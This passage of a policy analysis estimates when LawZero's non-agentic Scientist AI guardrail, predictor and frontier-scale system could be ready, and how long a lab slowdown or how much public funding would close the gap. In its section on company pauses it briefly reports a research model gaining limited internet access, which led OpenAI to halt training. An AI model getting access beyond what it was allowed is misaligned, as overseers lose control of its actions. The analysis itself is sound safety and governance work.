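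Their dates also move a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A forecast can move by a year in three months, and any estimate of D that uses it can move as much.

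A later date comes from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who expects artificial general intelligence in two to three years, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Three years from that October forecast is October 2029. That is generous, since agents could become dangerous well before they match people at everything.

### When each kind of Scientist AI might be ready

According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If the guardrail appears in the middle of that year and needs another year of testing against real agents before a lab can rely on it, it would be ready in July 2028. That is 18 months from January 2027, made up of 12 months of serial research and six of scaling.

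The scientific predictor would take three years on the schedule used for the earlier cost estimate. If two of those years are serial research, it would be ready in January 2030. A frontier-scale system would be ready in January 2032 if research took three years, scaling took two, and someone supplied the billions it would cost. The 2032 date is the weakest guess because nobody has yet shown that the method works at a small scale.

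| Scientist AI role | Ready | Slowdown if T_A is July 2027 | If T_A is July 2028 | If T_A is October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | July 2028 | 12 months | None | None |
| Scientific predictor | January 2030 | 30 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| Frontier-scale system | January 2032 | 54 months | 42 months | 27 months |

Even unlimited money wouldn't remove the need for a slowdown in the early scenario. If scaling took no time, the guardrail would still be six months late, the predictor 18 months and the frontier-scale system 30 months. Half of the guardrail's delay and more than half of the other two come from research that LawZero can't speed up much by spending more.

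That is a problem for anyone hoping to solve this with funding alone, but it also means a modest slowdown could be very useful. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In the model, one year would be enough for the guardrail and two would nearly be enough for the predictor.

Wiblin suggested to Bengio that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered that the next year or two of engineering would go faster with more compute and more researchers, and that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success. This is a good argument for funding LawZero, but it doesn't make the work finish sooner. It also leaves open whether the same money would do more good if spent on making a slowdown possible.

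### Why the starting date matters

A slowdown is rarely a complete stop. If the labs work at a fraction s of their normal speed, the time left before agents become dangerous stretches from m months to m/s. To gain D months, they need:

s = m ÷ (m + D)

If the slowdown starts in January 2027, six months before the early date, the labs would have to spread six months of work over 18 months to gain the 12 months that the guardrail needs. That is a third of their normal speed. Working at half speed would gain only six months. The predictor would require slowing to a sixth of normal speed, and the frontier-scale system to a tenth.

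The later a slowdown starts, the more severe it has to be. If it started in April, with three months left, the labs would have to slow to a fifth of their speed for the guardrail and to a nineteenth for the frontier-scale system. By July, only a full stop would be enough. A government that wants a mild slowdown therefore has to impose it early, before the evidence of danger is as strong as the government would like.

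### Catching up with a lab's budget

The dates above assume that each system gets the money it needs. That is a big assumption for the frontier-scale system, so it also matters how long a Scientist AI project would take to match a lab's budget.

Let R be the resource gap, the lab's yearly budget divided by the project's. Suppose the project's budget grows by a factor g each year and the lab's by a factor f. The gap after t years is R × (f/g)^t, and it reaches 1 when:

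t = ln R ÷ (ln g − ln f)

If the project's annual growth factor (g) is no larger than the lab's (f), its budget never catches up. If the lab's budget starts 100 times larger and stays frozen (f = 1) while the project's triples every year (g = 3), the two are equal after ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

The actual gap is larger. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was about 260 times what LawZero can expect each year if the governments pay in full over three years. From that starting point, the formula gives these times to parity:

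| Yearly growth of the Scientist AI project | Lab's budget frozen | Lab's budget grows 1.7 times a year | Lab's budget grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.0 years | 34 years | Never |
| 3 times | 5.1 years | 9.8 years | 30 years |
| 5 times | 3.5 years | 5.2 years | 8.0 years |

Growth of 1.7 times a year matches the recent growth of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure, and 2.5 times is close to the growth of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. If the labs slowed from 2.5 to 1.7, a project that triples its budget every year would catch up with them about 20 years sooner, but it would still need almost ten years.

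The later the freeze starts, the longer it has to last. Each year that the lab's budget grows 2.5 times before the freeze adds about ten months to the freeze needed by a project whose budget triples each year.

The government commitment raises LawZero's budget once and then leaves it roughly flat, so its annual growth factor, g, is about 1, and even a permanent freeze would never produce parity. If the budget instead tripled every year from $73 million, it would reach about $18 billion a year after five years. Anthropic's compute bill has grown even faster, but Anthropic has customers and investors to pay it.

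A guardrail or a scientific predictor also doesn't need parity. The formula matters mainly for a full alternative that has to compete with the newest agents every year.

### Waiting for the cost to fall

A fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, as researchers find better training methods. If the cost falls by a factor e each year, a project can afford it after:

t = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln e

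*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The eight-month estimate makes e about 2.8. The paper's data end in 2023, and METR's finding suggests the pace could be faster now. If progress in training methods has doubled in speed, the compute needed halves every four months and e is about 8.

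The guardrail is already affordable, so it requires no wait. The scientific predictor needs $190 million to $440 million of compute and about $76 million for staff, data and testing. Only the compute gets cheaper. After paying for the rest, LawZero would have about $143 million of the government commitment left for compute. The high estimate is about three times that, so the price of compute would have to halve roughly 1.6 times, which would take 13 months at the 2024 rate. At the low estimate, the wait is three months. Because the halving time is uncertain, the longer wait could be between 8 and 23 months.

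LawZero would spend at least that long on serial research before it was ready for the largest training runs. If its early experiments stayed small, falling costs could make the predictor affordable by the time LawZero knew how to build it. In that case, the size of the government commitment would not delay the predictor.

A frontier-scale system would cost $6 billion to $53 billion. Even if salaries fell as quickly as computing costs, it would take three to five years for the cost to fall to what LawZero's government funding could cover. The system would then match the agents of 2026, so it would be competitive only if the labs had not improved theirs in the meantime.

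A freeze could also slow the fall in costs, because the labs do much of the research that makes training cheaper. If they stopped that work, only cheaper chips would reduce the cost. Assuming chips reduce it by a factor of 1.4 a year, the predictor's longest wait would rise from 13 months to more than three years. A slowdown designed to help Scientist AI should therefore allow research on efficient training to continue, at least where it doesn't also speed up agents, though in practice such research is hard to separate from research that does.

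### What companies have tried

OpenAI has paused twice. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both pauses gave OpenAI time to deal with its own safety problems and left its competitors free to continue.

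Anthropic at first committed only to admitting outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded from its October prospectus that it wouldn't carry out the rest of its proposed slowdown unless the whole industry did. It has since gone a little further, announcing on November 30 that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

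Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He included the longer period in an outline for legislation that would bind every frontier company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

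Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how little a 14-day wait for each generation of models would achieve. If today's AI is six generations away from one that Anthropic can't stop, the waits would total 84 days. With Amodei's longer wait of two to three months, they would total 12 to 18 months.

| Slowdown | Status | Longest delay it could cause |
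|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | Over | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's pause of its most capable models | Over | 11 days |
| Anthropic's delay in starting its next model | Under way | 6 weeks, unless extended |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted | 84 days over six models |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every company | Proposed | 12–18 months over six models |

Only the last of these could provide the 12 months the guardrail needs, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Häggström assumed, as a concession to Amodei, that progress stops during that time. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days delays the lab by only W × (1 − 1/k) days. With k at 1.2, a 14-day wait delays the lab by about two days and a 90-day wait by 15.

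The wait has more effect if AI improves itself quickly. With k at 10, the 14-day wait delays progress by almost 13 days and the 90-day wait by 81. A waiting period is therefore a poor way to give LawZero more time now, but it is a reasonable precaution against a sudden acceleration, which is why Amodei proposes it. He says Anthropic may lengthen it.

### What governments might do

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They want the option to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

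European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more direct, saying on September 16 that she would invite the leading AI companies to talks about slowing down, Unternehmen-Heute reports. Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero the same day. An invitation to talks provides no duration to use in the model, and most of the companies she would need to persuade are American.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the growth limits followed that schedule, they would begin in July 2028, a year too late for the early forecast but more than a year before the late one.

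### Limiting all training or only agents

A limit on all training would slow the labs most reliably, and it is easier to check because large training runs need many chips. But it could also stop Scientist AI. Training the 70-billion-parameter predictor and its Explainer would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a ban on runs above 10²⁵ would block it. A limit based on capability could also block a frontier-scale Scientist AI, because a non-agentic system can be very capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing in terms of capability, as moderating when AIs above a specified level are developed.

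Lawmakers could exempt non-agentic systems from a slowdown, but a lab might train a large predictor under the exemption and then turn it into an agent in a few weeks. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the training data and methods, and follow what the lab did with the model afterwards. Embedded evaluators with the access that Amodei proposes could probably do this.

A limit that applied only to agents would ban or restrict the training stage in which models practice using tools and completing long tasks. The labs could continue pretraining, and their research would keep making Scientist AI cheaper. Some of their researchers and chips might even move to non-agentic work, since that would be the part of the business that could still grow.

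Under an agents-only limit, the labs could keep building stronger pretrained models, which would need only the final stage of training to become agents once the limit ended. The line between agents and other models is also blurry, because reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems also makes it a better agent. And if Bengio is right that models pick up goals from imitating human text, the limit would not remove that source of danger.

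The required length also depends on whether the limit covers selling agents or only training new ones. Customers pay for much of the labs' research, so the labs' budgets would hold up if they could keep selling their existing agents. If they couldn't, and a lab's research budget halved each year, a Scientist AI project that tripled its own budget each year would reach parity in about three years instead of five. The labs would fight a limit on sales much harder than a limit on training alone.

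A short limit on everything above today's frontier is probably best for building a guardrail, because LawZero would start from an existing open-weight model and the limit would hardly affect it. For a scientific predictor or anything larger, an agents-only limit with strict inspection looks better, because the project would need large training runs and cheaper methods.

### Money and politics

In September, US President Donald Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a slowdown, according to Unternehmen-Heute. Their opposition matters because the labs with the most compute are American, and Meta controls one of them. An agreement that left out Meta would just give it time to catch up with the others.

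A slowdown could also be expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that those shares make up a record third of the country's wealth. If investors decided that growth was over, many people outside the labs would lose money too.

Investors don't seem to mind small delays. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay. One day's price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, and a six-week delay barely affects a company's future profits. A 30-month slowdown would affect them much more, especially at labs that have promised to pay for chips whether or not they can use them.

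Some critics of the proposed slowdown want stricter control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that racing for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, since Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leader does gain from rules that freeze everyone's position, which is a good reason for governments to set the limits but not a reason to think a slowdown would fail.

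### Competition with China

The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei shares this worry and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 12-month stop for the guardrail would use up that lead if Chinese labs continued at their usual speed.

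Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. If Chinese progress fell to half its normal speed, an American lead of six to 12 months would last 12 to 24 months. That would be enough time to develop the guardrail, and perhaps to do most of the work on the predictor, but not to develop a frontier-scale system, which would take 54 months. Nobody knows whether Chinese progress would slow by half, and Chinese labs would presumably put more effort into their own research once they had less to copy.

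Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, mainly restricting chip exports. This argument is convincing for a slowdown of months, but one lasting several years seems to require an agreement that includes China. The American and Chinese governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

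### A rush at the end

A pause might only delay progress, because companies would go on building data centers and researchers would go on having ideas while the labs waited. If the world's compute tripled each year, the first training run after a 30-month freeze could be about 16 times as large as the last one before it. Agents might then make up the missed improvement within a few months, and a guardrail built for the old agents would have to work on very different ones.

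Governments could reduce the rush by lifting the limit gradually, for instance by letting the largest permitted training run double every six months. They could also limit the supply of new chips, though the chipmakers would resist. The kind of pacing Amodei proposes would lead to a smaller rush, because the labs would keep training and releasing models, but more slowly.

The rush after a pause is most worrying if nothing useful happens during the pause. If LawZero finished a guardrail in that time, it could use the same cheaper chips to train larger versions as the agents grew. It would still have to find out what the new agents could do, which would again take time for research steps that have to be done in sequence. A gradual restart would therefore help LawZero more than a slightly longer pause with no limits afterward.

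### The cost of waiting

A slowdown could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a 30-month slowdown could lead to a great many deaths. Limiting only agents might reduce that number, because scientists could keep using today's models and non-agentic tools. A Scientist AI could help them too, but by the dates assumed here it would not reach full strength until 2030.

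But even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would save more lives in expectation than the delay would lose. With eight billion people in the world, lowering that chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. So the comparison depends on whether the slowdown would lower the risk by that much. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous AI might behave. He thinks it makes sense now because researchers can learn this from today's models.

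### Stopping alone

Some critics think a lab should stop even if nobody joins it. Häggström supports this position, called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), on moral grounds. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have also defended SURA, while Scott Alexander has argued against it.

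In the model, if the leading lab stopped alone, D would shrink by only the few months the next lab needed to reach the same point, and if a second-place lab stopped, D wouldn't change at all. A stop by Anthropic or OpenAI alone could give the guardrail the year it needs only if it persuaded other labs or a government to act as well. A leading lab giving up billions in revenue might persuade them, or its rivals might hire its researchers and take over its customers.

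## How much public money would be needed

Governments could pay for both a guardrail and a strong scientific predictor with about $190 million a year for three years. That is 1% of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, and less than three times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. A frontier-scale system would cost between 10% and 90% of OpenAI's research budget, far more than any government has offered for a Scientist AI.

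### Shares of one lab's budget

The table uses the earlier cost estimates to show what would be bought with different shares of the $19.18 billion that TechSpot reported. The first two rows show LawZero's government money spread over either five or three years.

| Share of OpenAI's 2025 research spending | Yearly budget | What three years of it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $44 million | A guardrail and less than half of a scientific predictor |
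| 0.4% | $73 million | A guardrail and most of a predictor, at the low estimates |
| 1% | $190 million | A guardrail and a predictor, at the high estimates |
| 10% | $1.9 billion | Nearly all of a frontier-scale system, at the low estimate |
| 100% | $19 billion | A frontier-scale system, at the high estimate |

A guardrail and a predictor would together cost about $290 million to $560 million. The two governments have promised up to $219 million, so LawZero is short by about $70 million to $340 million. One to three more countries paying as much as Germany (about $110 million each) would roughly cover that. This seems achievable, and Canadian AI minister Solomon already made the case for it at the September announcement, where he said no country could take on such a project alone, Unternehmen-Heute reports.

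The same approach wouldn't work for a frontier-scale system. Germany's promise comes to about $37 million a year over three years, so more than 50 countries would have to pay that much to reach even 10% of OpenAI's research budget.

These sums exclude the cost of running a guardrail for the labs' customers, which the companies that sell agents would have to pay.

### If lab budgets keep tripling

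The shares above use a 2025 budget, and the labs have grown since. If OpenAI's research spending tripled every year, the targets would move like this:

| Year | 1% | 10% | 100% | LawZero's share, at $73 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.19 billion | $1.9 billion | $19 billion | 0.38% |
| 2026 | $0.58 billion | $5.8 billion | $58 billion | 0.13% |
| 2027 | $1.7 billion | $17 billion | $173 billion | 0.04% |
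| 2028 | $5.2 billion | $52 billion | $518 billion | 0.01% |

Tripling is probably a little too fast. OpenAI's research spending grew about 2.5 times in 2025. Its total costs that year were more than $34 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), so research made up about 56% of them. If research took the same share of the roughly $21 billion OpenAI spent in the third quarter of 2026, research spending was running at about $47 billion a year, again about 2.5 times the 2025 figure. The $518 billion in the 2028 row is especially hard to believe, since it is more than 60% of what five of the largest technology companies together plan to invest in 2026.

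Even if OpenAI's research budget only multiplies by 2.5 each year, a government that wanted to keep up with 10% of it would have to raise its contribution more than sixfold between 2025 and 2027. Public science budgets don't grow that fast. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had held its total budget constant since 1981, according to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015). It had to pay for its next two major accelerators by cutting other spending.

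A scientific predictor doesn't have to keep up with the newest agents, so it makes more sense for governments to budget for the predictor itself than to promise a percentage of what a lab spends.

### Public money that already exists

Canada set aside C$2 billion (about $1.5 billion) for AI compute in its 2024 budget, nearly seven times the maximum LawZero commitment. The government divided most of the money among several programs (Government of Canada, 2025), and LawZero would have trouble using any of them to pay for its own chips.

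Up to C$300 million is to help companies pay for cloud computing. LawZero can't apply, because the federal industry department (ISED) limits this help to for-profit companies with a plan to sell a product, according to its *AI Compute Access Fund*. Even if LawZero could apply, the fund would cover only two-thirds of up to C$5 million in costs at a Canadian supplier, or at most about $2.4 million, which is enough for one complete attempt at a guardrail. In June 2026 Canada promised another C$700 million for this fund, according to DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026).

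Another C$700 million is set aside for building data centers. Cohere received the first grant, up to C$240 million toward a C$725 million project. LawZero's partners Hypertec and 5C could presumably apply too and reserve part of a new data center for LawZero. But Ottawa paid only a third of the cost of Cohere's project, and it gives priority to projects with a high return on public money. A nonprofit without sales would find it hard to promise that return or to raise the other two-thirds.

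The best fit is a planned public supercomputer. The Canadian government is offering up to C$890 million over seven years to whoever builds and runs it, according to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). Only nonprofits and universities can lead a bid. LawZero would probably be eligible, but it has never run a national computing center, and the deadline was June 1. Using the finished machine is much more realistic, because Canadian researchers are supposed to have access to it. A tenth of its capacity would be worth about $65 million.

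In 2025, the European Union planned up to five AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centers, for €20 billion. Von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe now plans seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). At the exchange rate implied by the LawZero announcement, each center would cost about $4.4 billion under the first plan and $4.7 billion under the second. Five percent of the cost of one center would be about as much as Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

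As a European research group, LawZero's Berlin office might be able to use a gigafactory. Von der Leyen has also proposed an "associated" EU membership for Canada, which could eventually help the Montréal team. But there doesn't seem to be any plan to reserve capacity for non-agentic AI, and LawZero would have to compete for computing time with companies that can pay.

National AI safety institutes have a purpose closer to LawZero's but much less money. Canada is adding C$50 million (about $36 million) to its institute's budget for research and model evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. That is about the high estimate for the cost of a guardrail. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that Germany opened its own institute in Berlin in August.

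These institutes could pay for small studies, and the Government of Canada (2025) has already joined the United Kingdom in funding AI alignment research. The institutes would probably help most by testing LawZero's guardrail, because a lab has little reason to rely on tests that LawZero runs on its own product.

### A "CERN for AI"

Governments could also set up a laboratory together. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", because European governments founded CERN by treaty in the 1950s and still share its costs.

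Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several versions. One would only supply compute to large AI projects. Another would work on public goods such as medical research. A third, a "CERN for AI Safety", would try to understand and control the behavior of AI systems, and a Scientist AI project would fit best there.

Lewis Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Bengio co-wrote, distinguishes an "AI Safety Project", which would carry out or support safety research, from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop frontier systems and share access to them. The distinction matters for the budget because a safety project could produce a guardrail or a scientific predictor, but a full alternative to agents would need a Frontier AI Collaborative.

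Neither proposal is a costed plan, but CERN gives an idea of what governments will pay. It spent more than $900 million in 2008, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), and probably spends more today. The 2008 figure is about 5% of OpenAI's 2025 research budget. It would easily cover the predictor, but only about half of what even a minimal frontier-scale system needs. CERN's experiments did, however, involve nearly 9,000 physicists around the world at the time.

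The main attraction of the CERN model is stability. CERN's constant budget protected it from swings in national science funding, and its member states gave its managers wide freedom in spending it. LawZero, by contrast, depends on a commitment that either government could delay. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that frontier AI may be easier to keep secure in one international institution than in many separate labs.

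Governments would have to agree on a treaty, a site and a budget before founding a new laboratory, and agents could become dangerous as early as mid-2027. The Sovereign Technology Alliance already exists, and Canada plans to expand it, according to DLA Piper. The Government of Canada describes it as a way to work with "trusted partners" on advanced technology. Adding a few countries to the alliance and funding LawZero through it would be much faster than founding a laboratory, and would probably raise enough money for the predictor.

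### Donors and investors

The German technology investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI on the day Canada and Germany announced their commitment. He will spend it over three to seven years, according to *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). That is about $8 million to $18 million a year for the whole field. If LawZero received all of it, which is unlikely, its yearly budget would rise by 11% to 25% on the three-year schedule.

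Donations are more useful than these percentages suggest, because donors can act quickly and don't usually require the chips to be in a particular place. Governments would learn the most about whether to pay for a predictor from a direct comparison of two small models, which would cost about $560,000. A donor could give several times that amount before officials finished drafting a funding agreement.

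Investors are also funding models that predict events. Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million in April for models that forecast geopolitical and market events, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The deal would value the company at roughly $335 million. Its backers include Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who used to work at Meta, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The round would bring in more than LawZero has raised from all its philanthropic donors.

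This is decent evidence that a system can attract investors without taking actions for its users, but weaker evidence that they would fund a Scientist AI. Businesses buy forecasts to make money, and a company that trained its model on how much its customers earned would break LawZero's rule against learning from the effects of answers.

LawZero could set up a company to sell forecasts and use the profits to fund research. But OpenAI also began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm to raise money, and Bengio would presumably want stronger protections than OpenAI had.

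### How much LawZero could spend well

Absorptive capacity, the amount that an organization can spend well in a year, is a serious limit on how fast public funding should grow. LawZero had about 40 people in July. At that size, a budget of $1.9 billion a year would come to almost $48 million per person.

Anthropic's research spending per employee gives a rough idea of how much money LawZero could use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at a rate of about $3.7 million a year on research for each employee, including those who don't do research. LawZero hopes to have 100 people by mid-2027, and at the same ratio it could then use about $370 million a year. So it could probably spend 1% of OpenAI's 2025 research budget well, but it would need about 520 people to spend 10%.

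These figures may be too generous. Anthropic knows how to turn chips into better models, while LawZero is still working out how to contextualize its data. A large budget could even do harm if it led LawZero to train a big model before small experiments had shown what to train.

Governments can deal with much of this by paying in stages, funding the small comparison first, then the predictor if the comparison works, and considering anything larger only after that. They could also pay several teams to try different designs, which would spread the management burden and show whether LawZero's results depend on who does the work. But researchers are reluctant to join a project that might lose its funding in a year.

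### Chips and slow procurement

If a Scientist AI project spent half its budget on renting H100s at $3 an hour, it could run about 3,600 of them on $190 million a year. On $1.9 billion it could run 36,000, or about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and on the full $19 billion it could rent about 2.3%. The world therefore has enough chips for a predictor, though a project that needed thousands at short notice would pay more for them.

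Governments can help by reserving capacity early. In October Germany announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more of its chips to the country, reportedly for at least €100 million. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. They thought Europe had the best chance of catching up in specific uses of AI. That focus would suit a predictor for one field of science better than a rival to the newest agents.

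Public programs can take a long time to deliver any compute. The Canadian government launched its fund for companies' cloud bills in March 2025. In May 2026 it announced 44 grants worth C$66 million, or 22% of the fund (Government of Canada, 2026).

The supercomputer has been even slower. Ottawa asked for proposals in early 2025, due April 14, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment*. A year later it formally launched the program and asked for bids. The winner must offer significant service within 18 months of signing an agreement. If Ottawa signed one in January 2027, researchers might get access around July 2028, a year after the early date for dangerous agents. Bennett Jones' *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025* warns that much of the country's public computing infrastructure will take years to develop.

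The Canadian government can move faster when it deals with one organization directly. It announced the data center program in December 2024 and finalized Cohere's grant in March 2025. Its commitment to LawZero took about seven months from the letter of intent. Direct deals involve less competition and scrutiny, so they are easier to justify for small sums than for billions.

Slow procurement also matters less for LawZero than it first appears. A guardrail needs few chips, which LawZero can rent. On the earlier schedule, the predictor's largest training runs would happen in 2029, after two years of smaller experiments, so a public machine that arrived in mid-2028 would still be useful for them.

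### What governments want in return

Governments usually want their money spent at home, and this can be expensive. Canada's fund for companies pays half the bill at a foreign cloud supplier and two-thirds at a Canadian one. Suppose the foreign supplier charges $100 for a job and the Canadian one charges $150. The company pays $50 either way, so it has no reason to prefer the cheaper supplier. But the government pays $100 if the company chooses the Canadian supplier, compared with $50 for the foreign one.

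An international project could face more such conditions if every country asked for its own office and chips. CERN shows that governments can avoid this. It had 22 member countries and a single site in 2021, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021).

Canada's rules are also looser than they sound. According to Torys, bidders for the supercomputer have to "prioritize" keeping data in Canada, and they can have some foreign involvement as long as no foreign party can easily cut off access. That condition could help safety, since a guardrail is of little use if someone abroad can switch it off.

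A bigger worry is that the governments will later want agents. Canada wants 60% of its businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and has promised all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents", according to DLA Piper. It is also putting 14 times as much new money into companies' compute bills as into its safety institute. A government that had paid for a powerful predictor might reasonably want it to carry out tasks as well, and a lab could turn it into an agent in only a few weeks.

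Governments that want agents also have a reason to pay for guardrails, so this risk is small for LawZero's first product. It is much larger for a frontier-scale predictor, which would be worth a lot of money if turned into an agent. The funders could write the restriction into their agreement with LawZero and require unanimous approval for any change. That would help if one government changed its mind, but not if they all did after a rival country pulled ahead.

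### Trading money for time

Extra funding can substitute for part of a slowdown. In the earlier model, unlimited money would save six months on the guardrail, 12 on the predictor and 24 on a frontier-scale system, but it wouldn't shorten the serial research.

A slowdown can also replace funding. At the 2024 rate of progress, waiting eight months would halve the high estimate for the cost of the predictor's research compute, from $440 million to $220 million. LawZero would have to pay 100 people for those eight months, which would cost about $15 million. The net saving would be around $205 million, nearly as much as the whole government commitment.

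The saving is worthwhile only if the labs slow down too, because otherwise their agents would have eight more months to become more dangerous. LawZero would also need funding throughout the slowdown. If the labs stopped for 30 months and LawZero's money ran out after 12, the remaining 18 months would do little to advance the predictor.

For the frontier-scale system, a slowdown is worth much more than any likely grant. If OpenAI's research budget grows 2.5 times a year, 10% of it will rise from about $4.8 billion in 2026 to $12 billion in 2027. If OpenAI's budget were frozen for that year instead, a project trying to match 10% of it would need about $7 billion less, which is more than 30 times the government commitment to LawZero.

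Governments can also fund work that would make a slowdown possible, such as training inspectors and developing ways to check what a lab is doing with its chips. LawZero already has enough money for a guardrail and isn't ready to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a predictor, so the next $50 million or so of public money would probably do more good in inspection. The case for funding the predictor would be much stronger once the small experiments had shown that contextualized training works.
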